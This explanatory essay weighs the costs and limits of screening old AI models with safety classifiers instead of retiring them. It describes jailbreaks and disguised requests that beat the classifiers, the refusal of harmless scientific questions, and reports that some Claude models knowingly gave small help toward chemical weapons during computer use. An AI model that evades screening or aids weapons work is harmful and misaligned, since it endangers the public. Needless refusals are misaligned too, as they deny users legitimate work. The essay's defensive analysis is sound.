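Some GPT-4o users objected that they were paying for one model and getting another without asking for the change. They had a point, because many of them wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversations, which were the ones being redirected. A business that uses GPT-4o to sort invoices would never notice the redirection, but for a user who confides in the model, it is close to a partial retirement because they lose the model when it matters most to them.

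Redirection also helps only if the second model handles the conversation better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o shows that a newer model may handle it worse.

Redirection works less well for businesses that use the API, because the second model might return its answer in a format the customer's software can't read, as happened when Tursio changed models. A clear error is often easier for a program to handle.

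### What it costs for a little-used model

Suppose an old model gets 1,000 requests a day, or 30,000 a month. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from the Claude app and found that inputs averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers 607. Dubach gives Opus 4.6's launch price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the old model has the same price and its requests and answers are the same size as those in the sample, each request brings in about 11 cents.

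Another assumption is that the classifier is a small model that costs $1 per million tokens it reads. The first-generation system reads everything, which costs about 2 cents a request. The version with a probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The hosting figure is Antra's guess of $25,000 a month for the machines that run Opus 3. The last assumption is that connecting and testing the classifier takes $40,000 of engineers' time, spread over a year.

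| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Hosting the model | 25,000 |
| Screening, first generation | 600 |
| Screening, with a probe | 33 |
| Engineering work | 3,333 |
| Income from customers | 3,350 |

On these assumptions, the developer loses more than $21,000 a month before it screens anything. First-generation screening adds 2.4% to the hosting bill, and screening with a probe adds about 0.1%. Hosting costs roughly the same however few people use the model, while screening costs less as use falls. A developer may have good reason to retire such a model to free the machines, but the computing cost of the classifier is too small to justify retiring it.

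The engineering work costs far more than the screening, and the $40,000 is only a guess. A thorough test would add to the cost, since Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for its first one. But if the classifier determines most of the system's robustness, the developer could rely largely on the tests it already ran for its newer models.

Classifiers add proportionally more compute when the model they guard is small. If the guarded model uses as little compute as the classifier, the first-generation system would add about 89% to the compute for each request. The two-stage version would add roughly 25% without a probe and about 3% with one. So a developer could protect a large old model with a text classifier it already has, but would probably want to fit a probe for a small one.

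These estimates agree fairly well with Anthropic's report that the probe system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4's traffic. OpenAI's figure of up to 16% for safety reasoning in some launches is much higher, but it covers more than weapons and includes a slower model that reasons about a written policy.

### Disguised requests

Determined experts can still beat these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, beat the classifier on three Claude models with little loss of accuracy.

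Old models may be easier to protect against disguised requests than new ones. For a disguise to work, the guarded model has to understand a message that the classifier doesn't. A leading model can follow riddles and ciphers that a much smaller classifier misses. A two-year-old model has less of an advantage, or none, over a classifier built this year. Disguises also reduce the model's accuracy. Two such attacks cut Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Nobody seems to have compared how well disguises work on old and new models, but it would be easy to run the same disguised requests on both with the same classifier.

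### Innocent requests that look harmful

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means many refusals for a popular model. Opus 4.6 received about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter on one day in August 2026, and at that rate the system would have refused about 585 of them. If one request in 100,000 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most about 12 of the 585 would have been real attempts, and the rest would have come from people with ordinary reasons for asking.

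Customers who ask scientific questions are more likely to have harmless requests blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. If a firm built a laboratory assistant on an old model, a new classifier could break the product almost as badly as retiring the model would.

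Anthropic can exempt such customers from the classifiers after checking them by hand. The same exemption could suit researchers who need an old model without filters that affect its answers. But everyone else's protection then depends on how carefully the company chooses whom to exempt, and on those customers keeping their API keys secure.

### Harm that doesn't show in the text

The results above all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a developer can specify fairly precisely what a model shouldn't explain. Anthropic can write rules for another subject and train a new classifier, but that works only if harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Many requests made for fraud look harmless, although account monitoring might reveal that one customer had sent 5,000 payment reminders to strangers.

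Explicit sexual text is much easier to recognise, yet Opus 4.6 produced it in response to all ten of TechCrunch's requests. Anthropic could presumably detect such text but had chosen not to block it. When a developer doesn't think a harm is serious enough to block requests, an old model's weaker refusals remain the main protection.

Emotional dependence is harder to catch with a classifier because it can build up over months without any single message that should be blocked. For example, "You're right, and I'm always here for you" is harmless in most conversations. Adam Raine's messages did trigger alerts, so responding better to those alerts might have helped more than adding a new classifier.

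Models that operate computers cause a similar problem, since the harm may lie in a series of clicks. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use settings, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Both models had the higher level of protection. A classifier trained on questions and answers might not recognise an order form that a model is filling in one box at a time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their classifier only in a chatbot.
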